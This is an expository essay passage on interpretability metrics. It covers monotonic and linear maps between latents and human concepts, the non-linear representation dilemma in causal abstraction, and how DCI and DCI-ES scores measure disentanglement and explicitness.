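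A linear map also lets readers predict the latent for objects larger than any they have seen, and it makes weighted explanations easier to interpret. Suppose a latent encodes size s as s¹⁰, and a classifier gives that latent a weight of 1. An object of size 0.5 then contributes about 0.001 to the score, and an object of size 1 contributes 1. A reader who takes the latent for "size" would expect the second contribution to be double the first, but it is about a thousand times as large.

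In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues allow applications to relax the monotonicity requirement.

### What continuity already guarantees

Some monotonicity comes for free. Suppose f turns every size between 0 and 1 into a single latent, f is continuous, and no two sizes get the same value. Then f always rises or always falls:

1. Take any two pairs of sizes, x₁ < y₁ and x₂ < y₂.
2. Slide the first pair steadily into the second, so that x(t) = (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂ and y(t) = (1 − t)y₁ + t·y₂, with t going from 0 to 1. At every moment, x(t) < y(t).
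3. The difference f(y(t)) − f(x(t)) changes continuously. It is never 0, because different sizes have different latents.
4. The difference therefore keeps its sign. If the latent rises from x₁ to y₁, it also rises from x₂ to y₂.

In the shuffled code, m1 falls between some sizes and rises between others, so it must jump, and it does so at the bin edges.

The usual layers of a neural network are continuous, so if the images also change gradually with size, an encoder with one latent for size can violate monotonicity only by *folding*, or giving the same value to different sizes. For example, the latent |2s − 1| is 0.5 for both s = 0.25 and s = 0.75. It satisfies D1 because it depends on size alone, but it does not determine the size.

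This guarantee does not hold when a factor takes only discrete values. The sprites in dSprites come in six sizes, and a continuous encoder could put them in any of 720 orders, only two of which are monotonic. The latent could rise and fall between the six sizes without affecting any image in the dataset. A researcher could detect a non-monotonic order by drawing sprites of intermediate sizes, because the proof shows that some of them would have to share a latent value.

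### Monotonic but nearly useless

In what we can call the *cliff code*, the first latent rises from 0 to 0.01 as size goes from 0 to 0.5, climbs to 0.99 by size 0.51, and then rises slowly to 1. The second latent encodes brightness, as before. Objects of size 0.10, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 get the values 0.002, 0.009, 0.991 and 0.999 in the first latent. This latent always rises with size, so it satisfies both conditions for alignment.

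A person turning the size knob would see the latent barely change, then jump, then barely change again. They would probably name the latent "large", which suits a yes-or-no concept but not size. Even a little noise hides the rest of the information about size. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, an object of size 0.10 gets a higher reading than one of size 0.45 about 31 per cent of the time.

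A limit on steepness would exclude the cliff. For example, one could require that any change in size change the latent by between half and twice as much. This standard lies between requiring a linear map and requiring a monotonic one, but choosing the limits would take evidence about which maps people can follow.

### Hue, weekdays and shapes

Monotonicity also requires the factor to have an order, and hue has none, because the colours form a circle. A single continuous latent can't even keep all hues apart. Let f(θ) be its value for the hue at angle θ, and compare each hue with the one opposite:

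d(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°).

Suppose a single latent varies continuously with hue. Let d be its value at one hue minus its value at the opposite hue, such as red and cyan. Half a turn around the color wheel swaps the two hues and reverses the sign of d, so d must be 0 somewhere on the way. At that point, two opposite hues have the same latent value. Using both the sine and cosine of the hue angle as latents avoids this, but neither is monotonic over the full circle.

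Whether a weekday latent is monotonic can depend on which day the week starts. A latent that numbers Monday to Sunday from 1 to 7 rises throughout the week if the week starts on Monday, but not if it starts on Sunday, because the values then run 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

The three sprite shapes have no natural order. A latent that gives each shape a different number puts them in one of six possible orders, none more correct than the others. The simplest map a person can use to read the latent is a three-row list. Unordered factors like shape need block-wise alignment instead of monotonicity.

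### What people find easy to predict

Marconato and colleagues say that user studies could test whether people can work out a map. Psychologists have studied a similar question under the name *function learning*. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a bar, guesses the length of a second bar, and then sees the correct length. After many trials, the guesses show what relation the participant has learned.

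People usually learn the relation between two quantities fastest when its graph is a rising straight line, then a falling line, and then a curve that changes direction. In the 1970s, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed that people try out possible relations in roughly this order. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) used each participant's guesses as the correct answers for the next participant in a chain. Most chains moved towards a rising straight line, even if they started from random pairs of lengths. In other experiments, people who had learned a curve tended to continue it in a nearly straight line beyond the lengths they had practised.

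These results favour the linear standard, especially if people will encounter objects outside the range they know. They also suggest that a latent named "size" should increase with size. A latent that decreases with size also satisfies D2, but flipping its sign easily fixes this. However, the participants had many trials with feedback and never had to name anything, so the experiments can't show how much curvature someone interpreting latents would tolerate.

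### Maps that match any algorithm

Researchers who study how networks compute also have to decide how complicated a map may be. They propose an algorithm with named intermediate variables and test whether a network carries it out. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong if the map's complexity is not limited. Its *alignment map* φ links a network's hidden states to an algorithm's variables. Unlike the use of "alignment" above, this one doesn't involve a person's concepts.

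Suppose the algorithm stores an intermediate result in a variable v. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and record the hidden state of the same layer for each.
2. Apply φ, which is invertible, to turn each hidden state into a list of new coordinates.
3. In the first list, replace the coordinates assigned to v with those from the second list.
4. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish its computation.
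5. Check whether its answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap of v.

The score is the percentage of trials in which the answers match. Researchers train φ to make this score high, so a very flexible φ may produce the matches itself.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect φ exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
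- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses φ as a huge lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so φ can put the algorithm's variables into some coordinates and the remaining information into the others. Swapping coordinates creates combinations that no input produces. These combinations are countable, but uncountably many hidden states lead to each answer. The inverse of φ can therefore send each combination to an unused hidden state that gives the answer the algorithm requires, even if the network never used the algorithm's variables.

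### Trained and untrained networks

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. One task, described earlier, was comparing two pairs of objects. They tried using the neurons unchanged, a linear φ, and a non-linear φ that was itself a reversible neural network.

The score for an algorithm that compares each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer with the linear map, as earlier work had found, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the non-linear map. So the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. The most complex map still scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

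The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object itself. With all three kinds of map, its score stayed near 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the hidden states seemed to contain the necessary information.

In the other task, a language model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The algorithm's only variable records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet a non-linear map gave a perfect score for all four before they were trained. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models because they can't do the task, so this evidence is purely experimental.

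The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout, including before training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100 per cent only once the model was fully trained.

These results and the shuffled code show the same weakness. If the map can be complicated enough, almost any representation that keeps the necessary information will match almost any description. A match then shows little more than that the information is present, and the original input already contains that information.

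Requiring φ to be continuous would not solve this, because the reversible networks in these experiments were also continuous. Continuity restricts a map strongly when one factor determines one latent, but only weakly when the map can combine many numbers. D1 is therefore valuable even if we care only about simplicity, because it reduces the problem to maps from one factor to one latent.

### How much freedom to allow

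The problem is older than neural networks. Geiger and colleagues recount that, under early theories, a physical system carried out a computation if some mapping matched the system's states to those of the computation. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues argue that which mappings to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

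Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. When they trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the score was low. A map that had found a general variable for word order should have worked for any names. Testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough, since the high scores reported above also came from examples outside the training set. For a latent called "size", a better test would be to fit the map on squares and check it on hearts.

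The other remedy is to limit the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity, though they find no principled way to choose it. Researchers had already faced this problem with probes. They had tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise or measuring the length of its description, but neither method settled the problem. Even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the language model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

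If we allowed only single straight directions, we would miss regular patterns that networks use. Sutter and colleagues cite Joshua Engels and colleagues for the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark for numbers arranged along a helix. If the seven days are evenly spaced, they are about 51.4° apart, and moving three days ahead is a turn of about 154.3° from any starting day, which is as regular as a straight line. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn count a feature with several dimensions as linear if it behaves linearly under addition and scaling. I think the evidence justifies allowing circles and a few other regular shapes, but not removing all limits on the map.

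### Scoring simplicity

The linear version of DCI tests simplicity as well as mixing. Marconato and colleagues point out that a latent satisfies both D1 and D2 if it accurately predicts one factor, and only that one, in a linear regression. A latent can also satisfy both and predict its factor less accurately, because the map between them can be monotonic but curved.

The disentanglement score alone can't detect shuffling, though. For the shuffled code, the best linear prediction of size is 0.55 − 0.10 · m1, and the prediction of brightness is m2. The absolute weights give

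R = [0.10 0; 0 1], so P₁ = (1, 0) and D₁ = 1.

Dividing each row by its total hides how weak the first weight is, so the code gets a perfect disentanglement score even though the regression explains only 1 per cent of the variance in size. If the lasso penalty removes the weak weight altogether, m1 counts as a dead latent and the score is still perfect. Researchers therefore have to report the prediction error as well.

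Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure mixing and simplicity separately. For simplicity, they suggest taking pairs of values of one factor, with the others held fixed, and comparing two quantities:

(s − s′)² and ‖ E[m | do(s)] − E[m | do(s′)] ‖².

The first is the squared change in the factor, and the second is the squared distance between the average latents. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether larger changes in the factor go with larger changes in the latents. The table shows this correlation for ten objects, one from the middle of each size bin.

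| Code | Linear DCI disentanglement | Variance in size explained by linear fit | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 1% | −0.27 |
| Cliff | 1 | 76% | 0.95 |

The rank correlation detects the shuffled code but not the mixing, because both latents of the mixed code change steadily with size. It also gives the cliff code a nearly perfect score, because ranks depend only on which changes are larger, not on how flat the curve is on either side of the cliff.

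It isn't exactly a test of monotonicity either, since the cliff code always rises but scores below 1. Over a continuous range of sizes, a single continuous latent can score 1 only if equal changes in size always produce equal changes in the latent, so the map must be a straight line. But with two latents, sizes spread along half a circle would also score 1, even though one latent rises and then falls.

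Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, measure simplicity by how powerful a program has to be to recover the factors. They train probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot each probe's error against its capacity. *Explicitness* is

E = 1 − A / [ ½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*) ],

where A is the area between this curve and the lowest error reached with the representation, ℓ_b is the error of a baseline such as always guessing the average, and ℓ* is the lowest possible error. If the weakest probe already does as well as any other, E = 1. If the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows, E = 0.

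Eastwood and colleagues prove that perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) identify the factors up to order and element-wise changes, provided there are as many latents as factors and the measure of importance is suitable. If explicitness is also perfect, the weakest probe is linear and all variables have the same scale, only order and sign remain undetermined.

The score E depends heavily on how researchers measure capacity. Suppose a probe's capacity is the number of straight pieces it can use to recover size from the shuffled code. One piece leaves 99 per cent of the variance unexplained, and ten pieces recover the size exactly. If a researcher tries only these two capacities, E is 0.01. Adding a probe with 100 pieces raises E to 0.91, or to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, although the code is the same. Eastwood and colleagues found that switching between linear and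 logarithmic scales barely changed the ranking of representations, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes. The score is therefore better for comparing representations on one scale than for judging a single representation.

Explicitness also doesn't measure mixing. On the robot-arm images of MPI3D, thoroughly mixed factors had an explicitness of 1.0 with neural-network probes but a disentanglement of only 0.13. With random forests, which split on one latent at a time, explicitness fell to 0.72. People who read latents one at a time may be more like the forests.

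Across 30 representations, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with average performance on 14 further tasks when the programs solving them were linear. Explicitness is therefore a good guide to how easily a simple program can use a representation, but not to how easily a person can. On MPI3D, an autoencoder with 500 latents scored higher for explicitness than one with 10 (0.93 against 0.72), even though few people would choose to adjust 500 latents by hand.
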